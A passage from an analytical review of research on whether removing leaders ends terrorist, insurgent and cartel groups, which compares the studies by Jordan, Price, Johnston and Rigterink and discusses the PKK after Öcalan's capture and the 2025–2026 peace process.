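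This account does not explain why the Shining Path declined between the two arrests. Guzmán had groomed no successor. If losing him caused the departures and weakened the structure, then his capture did great damage, but too slowly to count as an immediate collapse. Jordan treats bureaucracy and support as conditions that determine whether a group survives decapitation, but decapitation may also weaken them.

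Jordan counts 288 incidents between 1995 and 2016 in which al-Qaeda or its affiliates lost leaders, more than a fifth of the nearly 1,300 incidents in her data. In 2014 she predicted that the deaths of bin Laden and other senior figures would probably not cause a significant decline, and she later cited the growth of new affiliates as evidence that they had not.

In the roundtable by Tankel and colleagues, Colin Clarke wanted to know more about what happened inside al-Qaeda after each death. Documents from the Abbottabad compound show that bin Laden was closely involved in running the organization until he died. Yet his death had little effect on affiliates in the Sahel, the region south of the Sahara, and middle managers could carry out the general strategy as they thought best. His successor, Ayman al-Zawahiri, struggled to inspire the same allegiance. Clarke asks whether bin Laden could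 have prevented the later split between al-Qaeda and the Islamic State. If he could have, his death did al-Qaeda great harm but also left the world with a second, rival organization, and a record of whether al-Qaeda survived would show neither effect.

Jordan's most successful prediction concerned the Islamic State. Her book examines 198 attempts to target its leaders and forecasts that, even if Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi died, the group would easily choose a successor and recover after a brief disruption. Baghdadi died in an American raid in October 2019. The group named a new caliph, and Whiteside notes that none of its provinces abroad renounced their allegiance. Jordan made this forecast even though the Islamic State was decentralized and got much of its local support by coercion. This is a problem for the theory, because people who help a group out of fear may stop once it can no longer punish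 them, so their support should be a less reliable source of supplies than real sympathy.

Jordan recommends that governments target the sources of resilience, for instance by offering social services in places where militants now win support by providing them. This follows from her theory, but her data on the loss of leaders can't show whether it would work.

### Does killing a leader create a martyr?

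A group may also gain from a leader's death. According to the martyrdom argument, supporters honor the leader as someone who died for the cause. Anger at the killing makes people who had stayed out of the conflict sympathize with the group, and some of them join. Existing members become more determined and take revenge. After Israel assassinated Yahya Ayyash, Hamas's chief bomb-maker, in 1996, four bus bombings killed more than fifty people. Jordan cites the bombings as a direct response to his death.

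Johnston objects that the argument assumes the leader was popular, when leaders often die because their own members have informed on them. He also objects that it assumes militants act mainly on emotion, when they usually weigh the likely consequences. A successful strike may deter people from joining an insurgency or taking over its leadership, because it is a sign that the government is strong and well informed.

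Jordan replies that not every killed leader becomes a martyr, and that revenge usually follows the deaths of popular leaders. A few people can carry out a revenge attack even if many others have become informers. Revenge can also be calculated, because a prompt attack shows that the group can still operate without its leader. She adds that a strike that fails to kill a leader may still kill civilians and give their relatives a motive for revenge.

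Her reply is convincing about revenge but less so about recruitment. A handful of angry members could have carried out the bombings after Ayyash's death without Hamas gaining any supporters. Martyrdom makes a group more durable only if the deaths attract more people than they frighten away, which the Ayyash case doesn't show. Johnston's finding that governments win more often after removing insurgent leaders fits his idea that such strikes deter recruits, but it would fit equally well if the groups simply lost good commanders.

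Jordan's 2009 results on killing and arrest don't follow the pattern expected from martyrdom either. A dead leader can become a martyr more easily than an imprisoned one, and the top leader is usually the most famous, so killing the top leader should be the riskiest choice. But she found that killing the top leader was more effective than arresting him, and that arrest worked better only for second-tier leaders. The Wilson Quarterly mentions one possible reason for that exception, which is that arrest doesn't create a martyr, but another is that prisoners talk. In Italy, Johnston notes, captured leaders of the Red Brigades provided information that the authorities used to dismantle the rest of the organization. An imprisoned top leader, however, may still send messages to followers or give them a reason to unite to free him.

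Killing a leader can also help a group by removing someone who was bad for it. Whiteside sees this in the death of Zarqawi, a controversial foreigner who led al-Qaeda in Iraq through a loose front of allied groups. A little-known Iraqi bureaucrat, Abu Umar al-Baghdadi, replaced him as political leader. Within months of Zarqawi's death, the movement began turning the front into a structured organization, the Islamic State of Iraq. It also set criteria for future leaders, including religious credentials and descent from the Prophet Muhammad's tribe. Losing Zarqawi pushed the group to develop the bureaucracy that, in Jordan's theory, protects a group when it loses a leader.

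## The case that a leader in place can restrain members or end a conflict

Price and Johnston think leaders keep violent groups going, while Jordan thinks established groups can survive without them. Other researchers point out that leaders also prevent violence. A leader may forbid attacks that members want to carry out, and may be the only person they would all obey if ordered to stop fighting. Removing such a leader could lead to more attacks or prolong a war, even if it also damages the group.

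### Why members may want more violence than their leader

The idea that leaders hold members back is an application of the **principal-agent problem**, in which a principal gives work to an agent who has different aims and can't be fully supervised. In a terrorist group, the leader is the principal and the members who carry out attacks are the agents. Rigterink's *The Wane of Command* (2020) draws on models by Jacob Shapiro and by Max Abrahms and Philip Potter, and tests this account using drone strikes in Pakistan.

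In these models, a leader controls members by giving them orders and punishing those who disobey. Both require contact, which helps an enemy find him. In Pakistan, leaders who feared drones gave up their phones, stopped holding meetings and went for months without speaking to their men. A new leader is likely to have even less control, because someone better at controlling members than his predecessor would probably have been leader already, and because his predecessor's death gives him a good reason to stay hidden.

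Whether a loss of control leads to more violence depends on what the members want. In simplified form,

attacks = c × L + (1 − c) × M,

where L is the number of attacks the leader wants, M is the number the members want, and c is the leader's degree of control, from 0 to 1. Suppose the leader wants 4 attacks a month and the members want 10. If c falls from 0.8 to 0.5, attacks rise from 5.2 a month to 7. If the members want only 2, the same fall in control lowers attacks from 3.6 to 3. The formula ignores any damage to the group's ability to attack, which would reduce the number in both cases.

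Rigterink gives several reasons to expect members to be keener on violence than their leaders. Leaders have usually been in the group longer and have seen attacks on civilians reduce its public support. Groups may also recruit members for their willingness to fight but choose leaders for other qualities, and a fighter may gain loot or a promotion from an attack that harms the group. Katarzyna Jasko and Gary LaFree studied more than 1,300 members of radical groups in the United States and found that leaders were less prone to violence than followers. Al-Qaeda's leaders repeatedly told their affiliates to kill fewer Muslim civilians, but the Iraqi branch ignored orders to stop beheading people.

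### Drone strikes that hit or missed leaders

Abrahms and Jochen Mierau applied this theory to drone strikes in 2017. They compared what militants attacked after strikes that killed a leader and after strikes that missed, and found that successful strikes led to more attacks on civilians. Because of limits in their data, they had to treat all the groups in Afghanistan and Pakistan as one, which left them with a single short series of events. If successful strikes became more common while violence was rising for other reasons, the strikes could wrongly appear to have caused the rise in such a series.

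Rigterink used the same hit-or-miss approach but followed 13 groups separately, from 2004 to 2015. She read 443 accounts of drone strikes, of which 137 described the target as a leader. American officials have an incentive to exaggerate the importance of the people they kill, so for her main results she kept only the 45 strikes on people whom Stanford University's Mapping Militants Project also lists as leaders. Fifteen killed the leader and 30 failed to, in some cases because he had already left or had not yet arrived, and in others because he was only wounded.

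Hits and misses were similar in most respects that Rigterink could measure, but hits came about two years later on average. The groups' attacks increased more than eightfold over the whole period, so she had to separate this trend from the effect of the hits. Leaving out some control variables, her equation is

ln(attacks + 1) = β × HIT + δ × TARGETED + group effect + month effect.

TARGETED is 1 when a drone strike aimed at the group's leader, and HIT is 1 when the strike also killed him. The group effect accounts for lasting differences in how active the groups were, and the month effect accounts for changes that affected all groups at once. β is then the difference between a hit and a miss. She estimated it separately for each of the six months before and after a strike. For the second month after, β was 0.39, which means 47.7% more attacks after a hit than after a miss, because e<sup>0.39</sup>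 is about 1.477.

The increase was 70.3% in the third month and 52.5% in the sixth. The estimates for the other three months were also positive but too small to distinguish from zero. Strikes that missed had no detectable effect. Attacks did not fall significantly below normal in the following months, which suggests that groups were not merely bringing forward attacks they had already planned. With the broader list of 137 strikes, the effect was weaker and significant only in the second month.

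The result depends heavily on how Rigterink treats al-Qaeda, whose leaders account for six of the 15 hits. She attributes 1,849 attacks to it, but the core organization and its branch in the Indian subcontinent carried out only 44 of these. Affiliates carried out the rest, mostly in Iraq and Yemen. When she counts only the 44, the increase disappears. Rigterink defends the wider count because al-Qaeda's leaders in Pakistan tried to control the affiliates, but she accepts that anyone who rejects it may have to conclude that killing leaders didn't change the number of attacks.

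The wider count also doesn't fit Rigterink's explanation well. A leader's death can weaken only the control he had, and the Iraqi branch was already disobeying orders. She suggests that a new leader has particular trouble controlling distant members, which would explain why the increase came mainly from outside Pakistan and Afghanistan, and why other researchers found that the drone campaign reduced violence in Pakistan's tribal areas. But local commanders in Yemen or Iraq might have increased their attacks for their own reasons.

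### Was it a loss of control?

Rigterink compared loss of control with three other explanations for the increase in attacks. A weakened group might replace a few ambitious attacks with many easier ones. It might attack to show that it was still strong or to take revenge, and the two motives would look much the same in the data. The strikes might also have killed civilians and so driven new recruits to the group.

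| Explanation | What should happen | What Rigterink found |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | More attacks on civilians, unclaimed attacks, splits and infighting | All of these increased |
| Loss of capacity | Smaller and easier attacks replace ambitious ones | No sign of this |
| Showing strength, or revenge | Prompt, openly claimed attacks on difficult targets | More claimed attacks and more attacks on military targets, but no rise in attacks on Americans |
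| Anger over civilian deaths | More attacks after strikes that kill civilians | No rise |

She concludes that loss of control is the most likely explanation. A group that wants to show its strength has no obvious reason to leave attacks unclaimed, and neither that motive nor revenge explains why members would start fighting one another.

Some of the evidence for her conclusion is weaker than it appears in the table. An attack can count as having more than one kind of target, and nearly all count as attacks on civilians. Groups averaged 5.07 attacks a month, of which 5.06 had a civilian target, so the finding about civilians mostly repeats the finding about attacks in general. Unclaimed attacks are better evidence, since leaders often disown violence they did not approve, but a leader may also order an attack and then deny it. The data contain only 40 instances of infighting.

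Rigterink also found that attacks increased mainly in the two groups with the strongest central control, the Taliban and al-Qaeda. Her theory predicts this, because a group with little central control has little of it to lose. But the Taliban result is based on a single hit, and al-Qaeda's depends on counting its affiliates.

A wish to show strength may explain more of the increase in attacks than she allows. She argues that the overall increase came too late to be a signal, since it became significant only in the second month. But claimed attacks, the ones that would send a signal, were already about 74% higher in the month of the strike. Both explanations could be right, since a new leader might order some attacks to prove himself and fail to prevent others.

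If loss of control is even part of the explanation, the earlier sections did not consider one way the third premise of the argument about AI can fail. That premise is that the rest of the system stops once the head is gone. Jordan's resilient groups carry on much as before under a successor, but in Rigterink's account the members do things the old leader would have forbidden.

### Cartels, allies and other groups

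Cartel leaders can also limit violence, even though they have no political cause to protect. Gabriela Calderón and co-authors (2015) studied Mexico after the government began targeting the heads of drug-trafficking organizations in 2006. They compared places affected by a leader's capture or death with similar unaffected places. Violence between traffickers increased, mostly in the first six months. Killings in the general population also increased and stayed high for longer. Removing a lieutenant seemed to increase violence only in places that mattered for transporting drugs.

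In another 2015 study of Mexican cartels, Brian Phillips found that violence fell at first after a leader's removal and rose later. The two studies differ on the first months, but both found that removing leaders did not bring lasting calm. Cartel leaders probably restrain violence more by settling who controls which territory than by being moderate. When a leader is gone, his lieutenants may fight over the succession while rival cartels try to take his routes.

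Christopher Blair, Michael Horowitz and Philip Potter (2022) found that removing a militant group's leader makes its alliances with other groups more likely to break down. Groups with allies tended to last longer in Price's data, so a broken alliance could leave a group more vulnerable even if it quickly replaced its leader.

Evidence on whether removing a leader deters other groups is mixed. Yasutaka Tominaga (2018) found that a leader's capture can deter groups the government had not targeted, perhaps because it shows them what the government can do. But Rigterink found that affiliates of the targeted group carried out more attacks after a drone strike killed that group's leader. Capture and killing may have different effects, and an affiliate that used to take orders from the dead leader is in a different position from an unrelated group that learns of an arrest.

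### Leaders as negotiating counterparts

A government that wants to negotiate an end to a war needs a **negotiating counterpart**, a person or body able to make an agreement that the opposing organization's members will keep. Even a violent leader can fill this role if he has firm control and is willing to make a deal, but a moderate leader whom nobody obeys can't.

Hakimullah Mehsud, the leader of the Pakistani Taliban, was reportedly ready for peace talks when an American drone killed him. According to Rigterink, his group then split over whether to hold the talks, and its attacks increased sharply. Peace deals were a realistic possibility in Pakistan, where researchers have counted 24 between the government and armed groups.

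Killing a leader doesn't always make a deal less likely. After the assassination of the Hamas leader Ismail Haniyeh in July 2024, some analysts thought Israel's government could claim victory, which would let it make concessions. Others thought the killing had destroyed trust and strengthened the hardliners, because Haniyeh belonged to the more moderate part of Hamas. Erdoğdu (2025), in *Leadership decapitation in civil war*, cites this debate in arguing that researchers have paid too much attention to whether decapitation weakens groups and too little to how it affects negotiations.

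Erdoğdu also objects to treating killing and capture as two versions of the same thing. A dead leader can't negotiate, whereas a prisoner can inform on his group, change sides or try to make a deal. The government can offer him his freedom, which it can't offer a leader who is still at large.

### What followed Öcalan's capture

Erdoğdu makes this argument through the case of Abdullah Öcalan, who founded the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) and launched its insurgency against Turkey in 1984. Turkish agents captured him in Kenya on February 15, 1999. By then the war had killed nearly 30,000 people. Scholars often cite his capture as a success for decapitation because the fighting soon declined.

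Öcalan's lieutenants first responded with a wave of attacks on Turkish forces and civilians. He opposed the attacks, and on May 6 the PKK's leadership declared it would follow his strategy. At his trial he offered to serve the state he had fought for fifteen years. The court sentenced him to death. In August he called for a ceasefire and told his fighters to leave Turkey. He also told several senior members to surrender, and fifteen returned to Turkey, where police arrested them all.

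Erdoğdu interprets these orders as Öcalan's way of solving two problems. He didn't know whether the PKK would still obey him, and he had to convince the government that it would. An easy order would have shown little, because members might have done the same thing anyway. Ordering fighters to abandon ground they had held for years was a better test of their obedience. It was also a sign that he was serious about peace, which the government had good reason to doubt.

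Öcalan's orders badly damaged the PKK. The Turkish army killed close to 500 fighters as they withdrew, and thousands of others left the organization. One militant later recalled that almost nobody thought the withdrawal was right, but nobody dared to challenge Öcalan. In the short run, his capture reduced the fighting partly because he was still giving orders. Price proposes a different mechanism, in which a group declines because it has lost its leader.

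The calm ended because the government refused to negotiate and continued its military operations. Öcalan began allowing fighters back into Turkey in 2002, and about 1,500 were there by the following summer. At a party congress in late 2003, members who wanted to give up the armed struggle won most of the executive posts, but Öcalan sided with their hardline opponents. The PKK ended its ceasefire on June 1, 2004, apparently on his personal order, although keeping it was the more popular option within the organization. Erdoğdu argues that Öcalan needed violence to force the government to negotiate and to hold the divided PKK together.

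In 2004 Öcalan wanted more violence than many of his members did, which is the reverse of the situation in Rigterink's theory. If his control had been weaker, there might have been less fighting. The same authority let him stop the war in 1999 and restart it in 2004.

In the long run, according to Erdoğdu, Öcalan's imprisonment complicated negotiations by giving the PKK two sets of leaders. The commanders in the mountains of northern Iraq gained power while he was in prison, so the government had to deal with both him and them. Talks that began secretly in 2006 collapsed in 2011. A public peace process opened in 2013, when a crowd of hundreds of thousands heard a message from Öcalan telling the PKK to disarm. That process collapsed in 2015, though Erdoğdu does not claim that the divided leadership caused the failure.

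Erdoğdu built the theory from this one case, so the case cannot also test it. No one can know how the war would have gone if Öcalan had stayed free or if Turkish agents had killed him. His capture would probably have looked like a success in a study that ended in 2003, but it might have looked like a failure in one that ended in 2012, the most violent year since the arrest.

### The 2025 call to dissolve

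A new peace effort began in October 2024, when Devlet Bahçeli, a far-right Turkish nationalist and an ally of President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, shook hands with pro-Kurdish members of parliament. Bahçeli then suggested that Öcalan might go free if he dissolved the PKK. In February 2025 Öcalan called on the group to disband, and in May it announced that it would. That July, some of its fighters put their weapons into a pit at a ceremony in northern Iraq.

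Turkey's parliament passed a law on August 10, 2026 to deal with former PKK members. Al-Monitor's *How Turkey's PKK amnesty law entwines Kurds' hopes with Erdogan's ambitions* (2026) describes it as the first legislation from direct negotiations with Öcalan. The vote was 468 to 88, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Parliament passes key law in ‘terror-free Türkiye’ process*. The law lets the authorities postpone prosecutions and sentences for five or ten years, but not for intentional killings. It came into force on August 18, but the authorities can apply these measures only after the security agencies verify that the PKK has stopped operating and given up all its weapons, and the National Security Council confirms this. The National's *PKK leader Abdullah Ocalan to stay in jail despite Turkish amnesty* (2026) reported that Öcalan himself is to remain in prison.

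The process has since stalled over which side should act first. The PKK's leadership said on October 8 that its last fighters had left Turkey, according to The Levant Files' *PKK Says Its Last Fighters Have Left Turkey* (2026), a blog post based on regional news reports. Their departure does not prove that they disarmed, and the council had not confirmed disarmament when it met on September 30. The movement wants Öcalan's release and a guarantee that fighters who return to take part in politics won't be imprisoned. In November, ANHA's *حركة التحرر الكردستانية* (2026), a report from a sympathetic news agency, described the movement's leaders as still committed to Öcalan's call but critical of the government for doing too little in return. Later that month the pro-Kurdish DEM Party said it had seen Öcalan's newly built prison quarters and called for him to have more freedom to advance the talks,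 according to Reuters' *Turkish pro-Kurdish party confirms improved conditions for militant who launched peace push* (2026).

If the PKK's dissolution holds, it will be hard to classify. One of Price's assumptions is that losing a leader affects a group for the rest of its life, so the PKK's disbanding 26 years after its leader's capture would count in favor of decapitation, even though the group announced its end because that leader told it to.

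### Why members obey a prisoner

Öcalan's influence came partly from how he had run the PKK before his capture. He had founded it, built its ideology around himself and eliminated rivals. Erdoğdu expects a captured leader to keep his influence if he has personal charisma, is popular with the people the group says it represents, and has encouraged a cult of personality. In Price's theory, these traits make a group vulnerable because they make its leader hard to replace. If Erdoğdu is right, they can also keep members loyal to a leader in prison, so capturing him may not remove him from command.

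Fighters' loyalty to Öcalan seems to have survived into the current peace process. Meghan Bodette of the Kurdish Peace Institute spent a week at the PKK's mountain bases and found that fighters had accepted the end of the war without knowing what reforms they would get in return. Al-Monitor's *PKK rebels in the mountains unconditionally back Ocalan's 'peace' talks with Turkey*, which summarizes her account, attributes this to their unquestioning loyalty to Öcalan. But fighters at a base may not feel free to criticize him to a visitor, and the PKK may have had other reasons to stop fighting in 2025. The 1999 withdrawal is stronger evidence, because members obeyed an order they disliked and that got many of them killed.

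Fear also played a part. Leaving the PKK could mean death or arrest, and in 2003 the leaders who wanted to abandon the armed struggle fled its territory because they feared assassination. A prisoner can't punish anyone himself, so his threats depend on outside commanders willing to enforce his orders. Öcalan had such commanders in 1999 and 2004. If they had united against him, his popularity alone might not have been enough.

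His influence also depended on the Turkish government, which decided not to execute him and controlled who could visit him. It generally allowed visits from lawyers, relatives and politicians during negotiations, and stopped them when fighting intensified. The government can therefore silence the person it is negotiating with, but if it does so for too long, the commanders will have to make decisions without him and may be less willing to follow him when he reappears.

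A captured leader can also lose his authority by seeming to work for his captors. In 1985 Nelson Mandela refused the South African government's offer to release him if he renounced violence. If he had accepted, his followers might have trusted him less when real negotiations began. In 2019 the Turkish government tried to use Öcalan in Istanbul's mayoral election, and he called on the Kurdish movement to stay neutral, but the opposition won. Voters could ignore him at no risk to themselves, so the result is weak evidence of whether fighters would.

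Öcalan's authority might erode more slowly if he repeatedly fails to deliver anything. His followers withdrew in 1999 and got no negotiations in return, and in 2026 he still can't guarantee that they will stay out of prison. A leader who negotiates with a government also has to persuade his own side that the government will keep its promises, which is difficult when it won't release him.

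## Why the studies reach opposite results

The figures in these studies conflict less than their conclusions do. In Jordan's 2009 data, 17% of leadership losses were followed by the group's collapse. Price reports that 40 groups ended within two years of losing a leader, about 20% of the 204 removals he recorded. The samples cover different years and different ranks of leader, so the figures match only roughly. Yet Jordan called decapitation "a misguided strategy", while Price advised governments willing to use it to strike as early in a group's life as they can. Jordan and Price differ mainly over what to compare those percentages with and how long to wait before calling a removal a failure.

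### How long to wait

Price criticizes Jordan's 2009 study for using a two-year deadline. Johnston makes a similar criticism, though he accepts a strict deadline as a test of immediate effects. His own main results cover only the year of the attempt, a shorter period than Jordan's, so the deadline can't explain why he and Jordan disagree.

In her 2012 review, Jordan replies that 70% of the groups in Price's data that lost a leader did not end within two years, and asks how long they took to end. If a group declines ten years after losing its leader, something else may well have caused the decline.

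Price had already partly answered Jordan's objection. He included a two-year version of his model to compare his results with Jordan's, and in that version a group's risk of ending was still much higher after a leader's removal. That supports a short-term effect, but not his further claim that removal works slowly. That claim depends on the version in which the effect never wears off, and Jordan's objection applies in full to that version.

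### What to compare a removal with

Both sides could be describing the same events. Suppose that 100 groups lose a leader and 17 of them end within two years, while 5 of 100 similar groups that keep their leaders end in the same period. Removal fails 83% of the time, but it also multiplies the risk of ending by 17/5, or 3.4. If groups end at a steady rate, a survival model would give a hazard ratio of about 3.6, the bottom of Price's range.

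A government might care more about how often removing a leader ends a group that would otherwise have survived. Five of the 17 groups that ended would have ended anyway, so removal accounts for 12 endings, or about one for every eight groups that lost a leader.

All of this depends on the 5, which is a made-up figure for groups that kept their leaders. Price estimates that the average terrorist group lasts 16.2 years. If groups end at a steady rate, about 12% would end in any two years, and 17% is only about 1.5 times that. But his average includes groups that lost their leaders. If removal does shorten groups' lives, the figure for groups that kept their leaders must be lower than 12%.

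Johnston criticizes earlier security research for having no comparison group, saying it looked only at cases in which a leader died or went to prison. This is unfair to Jordan's 2009 study, which also covered groups that never lost a leader, as Johnston mentions later in his article. His stronger point is that groups that lose a leader may differ from the rest to begin with, so he compared successful attempts to remove leaders with failed ones.

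Jordan objects that groups whose leaders survived one attempt may have lost leaders in others, and that Johnston should have used groups that had never lost a leader as the comparison. Some groups do appear on both sides of the comparison, but this probably makes Johnston's estimate of the effect of removing a leader too low. If earlier losses had weakened the comparison groups, more of them would have collapsed after a failed attempt, which would have narrowed the difference between successful and failed attempts.

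Jordan is right that the two comparisons answer different questions. Comparing hits with misses shows what the loss of the leader adds once a government has attacked. A government deciding whether to start a campaign of strikes also needs to know the effect of misses, because, as Jordan points out, a group can learn from a miss how to protect itself better. Johnston found no clear harm from misses in an extra analysis that adds years without any attempt, but those years fall within wars and don't represent groups that governments left alone.

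Jordan also suspects that population distorts Johnston's results, because governments that succeeded against their targets tended to rule more populous countries. Johnston answers that the difference disappears once he adjusts for other features of the cases. Jordan later found that groups in populous countries withstand the loss of a leader more easily. This is a better defense of Johnston's results, because population would then have hidden some of the effect he was looking for.

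Failed attempts are also easier to hide than successful ones, but Johnston expects insurgents to publicize them because a narrow escape makes the government look incompetent. He adds that missing cases would bias his results only if they clustered around the ends of wars, when reporters usually pay the most attention.

### Which groups and which leaders

Before Jordan's study, Lisa Langdon and two colleagues concluded that groups can generally change leaders without collapsing. Price objects that they studied only nineteen groups, which spanned more than 250 years and included both the Shining Path and the Mormon Church.

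Price limited his own data to groups that posed a real threat. This excluded the Autonomous Decorators, a German group whose only recorded attack was throwing bags of paint at the interior ministry. The rule is sensible, but it may also exclude some of the quickest successes. If police arrest a leader after the group's second attack and the group dissolves, it will usually not enter his data.

Jordan argues that Johnston got different results partly because he studied different organizations. Most terrorism datasets require a group to have attacked civilians, whereas Johnston required a guerrilla campaign of at least a month. But she admits she has not seen a satisfying account of how terrorists and insurgents differ. Johnston took his list of insurgent leaders from a database of terrorist organizations, and both the Shining Path and the PKK are in his data, so the difference in labels can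 explain only part of the disagreement.

Johnston's list of 46 successful removals runs to 2009 but includes only five from after 2003. One of the five is Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, whose group survived him. She also says that Johnston left out the years after 2003, when many removals failed to destroy the group. He did not leave them out entirely, but he included so few cases that her point still holds for most of the drone era.

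Jordan thinks Johnston divided his campaigns too early, at ten years, because she and Price found that the effect of decapitation fades when groups are around twenty years old. Johnston reports that other cutoffs gave similar results, but he had only 27 cases from campaigns longer than ten years.

Another dispute is about rank. Price and Johnston count only top leaders, which Jordan thinks tilts their results toward success. That choice doesn't bias a study of what happens when a group loses its top leader, but the results shouldn't be applied to lieutenants. Jordan's stronger objection is that governments may already have killed many of the people around the leader. If a group loses five lieutenants and then its head, and collapses, Price and Johnston attribute the collapse to the last loss, even if all six contributed. Both reply that public sources don't reliably show who ranks where below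 the top. Price agrees that including every level would improve his study.

Jordan counts incidents instead of groups, which can tilt results far the other way. According to a 2023 review of her later book from NDU Press, the US National Defense University's publisher, Hamas survived 81 incidents. In a hypothetical dataset of Hamas and nine groups that each collapsed after a single loss, removal would have succeeded in 9 of 90 incidents (10%) but against 9 of 10 groups (90%).

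### What counts as success

Price measured survival, but a group can end without being defeated. In his data, the FMLN, an alliance of guerrilla groups in El Salvador, ended in 1991 because it signed a peace agreement. Johnston measured government victory, which separates outcomes like this from military defeat.

Studies of the same campaign can also reach opposite results if one counts attacks and another counts deaths. Johnston cites the political scientist Daniel Byman, who observed that Israel's targeted killings made Hamas's attacks less lethal but more numerous. Jordan doubts that weakening a group is enough. She warns, according to The Wilson Quarterly, that survivors may become deadlier when younger and more radical leaders take over.

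Some damage doesn't show up in any of these measures. *Were Drone Strikes Effective?* (2022) uses declassified letters between senior al-Qaeda members to judge the American drone campaign in Pakistan. The letters suggest that the strikes lowered the quality of al-Qaeda's personnel, made the group cut back on communication and other activities, and drove it out of its Pakistani haven. A study of whether groups survive would record only that al-Qaeda still existed. But the letters concern the whole campaign, which also killed ordinary members, so they can't show how much of the damage came from losing leaders.

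### Two biases that pull in opposite directions

Even if everyone agreed on samples and outcomes, two biases could still produce opposite results.

One reason the studies disagree is that long-lived groups have more time to lose a leader. Suppose that removing a leader has no effect. Ten groups form in 2000, of which five last two years and five last thirty. Governments capture the leader of every group that reaches its tenth year. In 2015, a researcher will find that the five groups that kept their leaders have ended and the five that lost them are still fighting, so removal will seem to have helped groups survive. This could explain at least part of Jordan's 2009 finding that groups that kept their leaders collapsed more often, although she also compared groups of similar age, which should reduce the problem.

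The other bias arises because governments may remove the leaders of groups that are already failing. Suppose that ten of twenty groups are healthy and ten are failing, and that over the next two years every failing group ends and every healthy one survives, whatever governments do. The failing groups have many informers, so governments remove the leaders of eight of them but of only two healthy groups. Eight of the ten groups that lost a leader then end, compared with two of the ten that didn't. Removal appears to have quadrupled the risk of a group ending, even though it had no effect.

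Johnston's list includes such a case. The Sri Lankan army killed Velupillai Prabhakaran in May 2009, after it had taken nearly all the territory held by the Tamil Tigers. Their defeat that year counts as evidence that decapitation works, although they were about to lose anyway.

The designs differ in how well they handle each problem:

| Comparison | Extra time to lose a leader | Groups already failing |
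|---|---|---|
| Jordan's overall shares from 2009 | Not handled | Not handled |
| Price's survival model | Handled, by comparing groups of the same age | Handled only as far as his control variables capture it |
| Price's natural deaths | Handled | Mostly handled, but with very few deaths |
| Johnston's hits and misses | Handled, because every case has an attempt | Handled if luck decided which attempts succeeded |
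| Rigterink's hits and misses | Handled | Handled on the same condition, with further adjustments for trends and for lasting differences between groups |

Jordan's overall shares probably understate the effect of losing a leader, because longer-lived groups have more time to lose one, which makes removal look useless or harmful. Price's hazard ratios probably overstate the effect, because groups that were already failing make removal look powerful. Johnston's estimate is less exposed to both problems, though informers could still bias it upward.

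### How Johnston and Rigterink could both be right

Johnston and Rigterink both compared successful attacks on leaders with failed ones. Johnston found that governments won more often after a success, while Rigterink found that groups attacked more often. The results are compatible if losing a leader ends some groups and leads others to attack more. Suppose ten groups each carry out ten attacks a month, and all ten lose their leaders. If three give up and the other seven increase their attacks to 15 a month, the total rises from 100 to 105.

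This doesn't fully explain the difference, because Johnston also found a drop in attacks when he adjusted for region and method. Timing could explain part of what remains. Johnston counted attacks by year, whereas Rigterink counted them by month for six months. A short burst of attacks could be hidden in a yearly total if the group then weakened.

The setting may matter too. Many of Johnston's cases are raids and battles in which government troops were already present and could exploit the confusion after a leader's death. A drone can't exploit that confusion, and Rigterink counted attacks worldwide, many of them far from the strike. Johnston warned against using his results to predict the effects of targeting leaders in Afghanistan or Pakistan.

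Rigterink considers her design more rigorous. She says that earlier hit-or-miss studies, including Johnston's, lacked data that varied both between groups and over time, so a general rise or fall in violence could be mistaken for an effect of the strikes. This describes Johnston's data poorly, since they cover 90 campaigns over nearly three decades. But he did mostly compare different campaigns with one another, while she could compare each group with its own past. Her result depends on attributing attacks by al-Qaeda's affiliates to al-Qaeda. Neither study's evidence on the number of attacks is strong enough to outweigh the other's.

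### What a better study would need

A better study would follow groups from their first attack, including those that dissolved after two or three. It would record every attempt on a leader, successful or not, along with the target's rank, and it would include groups that no government tried to decapitate. Events would need exact dates, because in yearly data a war that ended in March can look like the result of a leader's death that December. The researchers would also need to know how each group was doing just before the attempt, such as whether it was losing territory or members. They would then report group survival, government victory and violence side by side, over several periods chosen in advance.

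Finn's *Decapitation Nation* proposes sorting removals into strategic, operational and tactical ones, and separating formal terrorist organizations from informal actors. That would distinguish the death of a group's head from the death of a local commander, but Finn doesn't test whether removal works. *Introducing the Leadership for the Extreme and Dangerous for Innovative Results (LEADIR)* (Ligon, Logan and Harms, 2025) presents an open dataset of 280 terrorist groups and 295 leaders active between 2008 and 2017, but doesn't compare groups with and without removals. The dataset has barely more than one leader per group, so it would probably be more useful for comparing kinds of leader than for following what happens when one replaces another.

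The small number of cases may be the hardest limit to overcome. Johnston had 46 successful removals and Rigterink's main results rest on 15, so dividing either set by rank, age and type of group would leave only a few in each category. Governments know of failed attempts and informers that never reach the newspapers, and Price urges researchers with access to classified information to extend his work to lower-ranking leaders. Researchers without that access would then struggle to check the results.

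## Age, succession and whether a leader can be replaced

The third premise of the argument about AI is that once the head is gone, the rest stops because no successor takes over in time. Price and Jordan disagree about much, but both found that removing a leader has little effect on groups more than about twenty years old. Perhaps older groups are better at replacing leaders. If so, the premise holds only for some organizations, and we need to know why some leaders are easier to replace than others.

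### How quickly the effect fades

Price's headline hazard ratios, 3.6 to 6.7, assume that losing a leader matters equally at every age. When he tested that assumption it failed, so he ran another version of the Cox model in which the ratio can change over time. In that version,

hazard ratio = exp(2.17 − 0.073t),

where t is a number of years. The ratio shrinks by about 7% a year:

| t | Hazard ratio |
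|---|---|
| 0 (the first year) | 8.8 |
| 1 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 1.0 |

Price writes that the effect of removing a leader halves in about ten years, which agrees with the formula. He also writes that removal may have no effect at about twenty years, but the formula still gives a ratio of 2.0 at that point. The ratio doesn't reach 1, which would mean no effect, until almost thirty years.

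Statistical uncertainty could account for the difference, because the data include few old groups and any estimate for them is imprecise. If the 95% confidence interval at twenty years ran from 1 to about 4, Price couldn't rule out that removal has no effect at that age. This is only a guess, since he doesn't explain the figure of twenty years. Even if it is right, his best estimate is still that removal doubles the rate at which twenty-year-old groups end. He seems to accept this for al-Qaeda, which was more than twenty years old when bin Laden died in 2011, because he expected the death to make the group's end somewhat more likely. Yet he advises governments to consider spending less on killing and capturing leaders as a group approaches twenty.

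Price is also inconsistent about what t measures. In the main text, the ratio of 8.8 applies to a group in its first year, which makes t the group's age, but his footnote to the formula refers to years after the decapitation. For a group that is fifteen years old when it loses its leader, the ratio at that point is 2.9 if t is age. If t is time since the decapitation, the ratio starts at 8.8 and declines as the group recovers.

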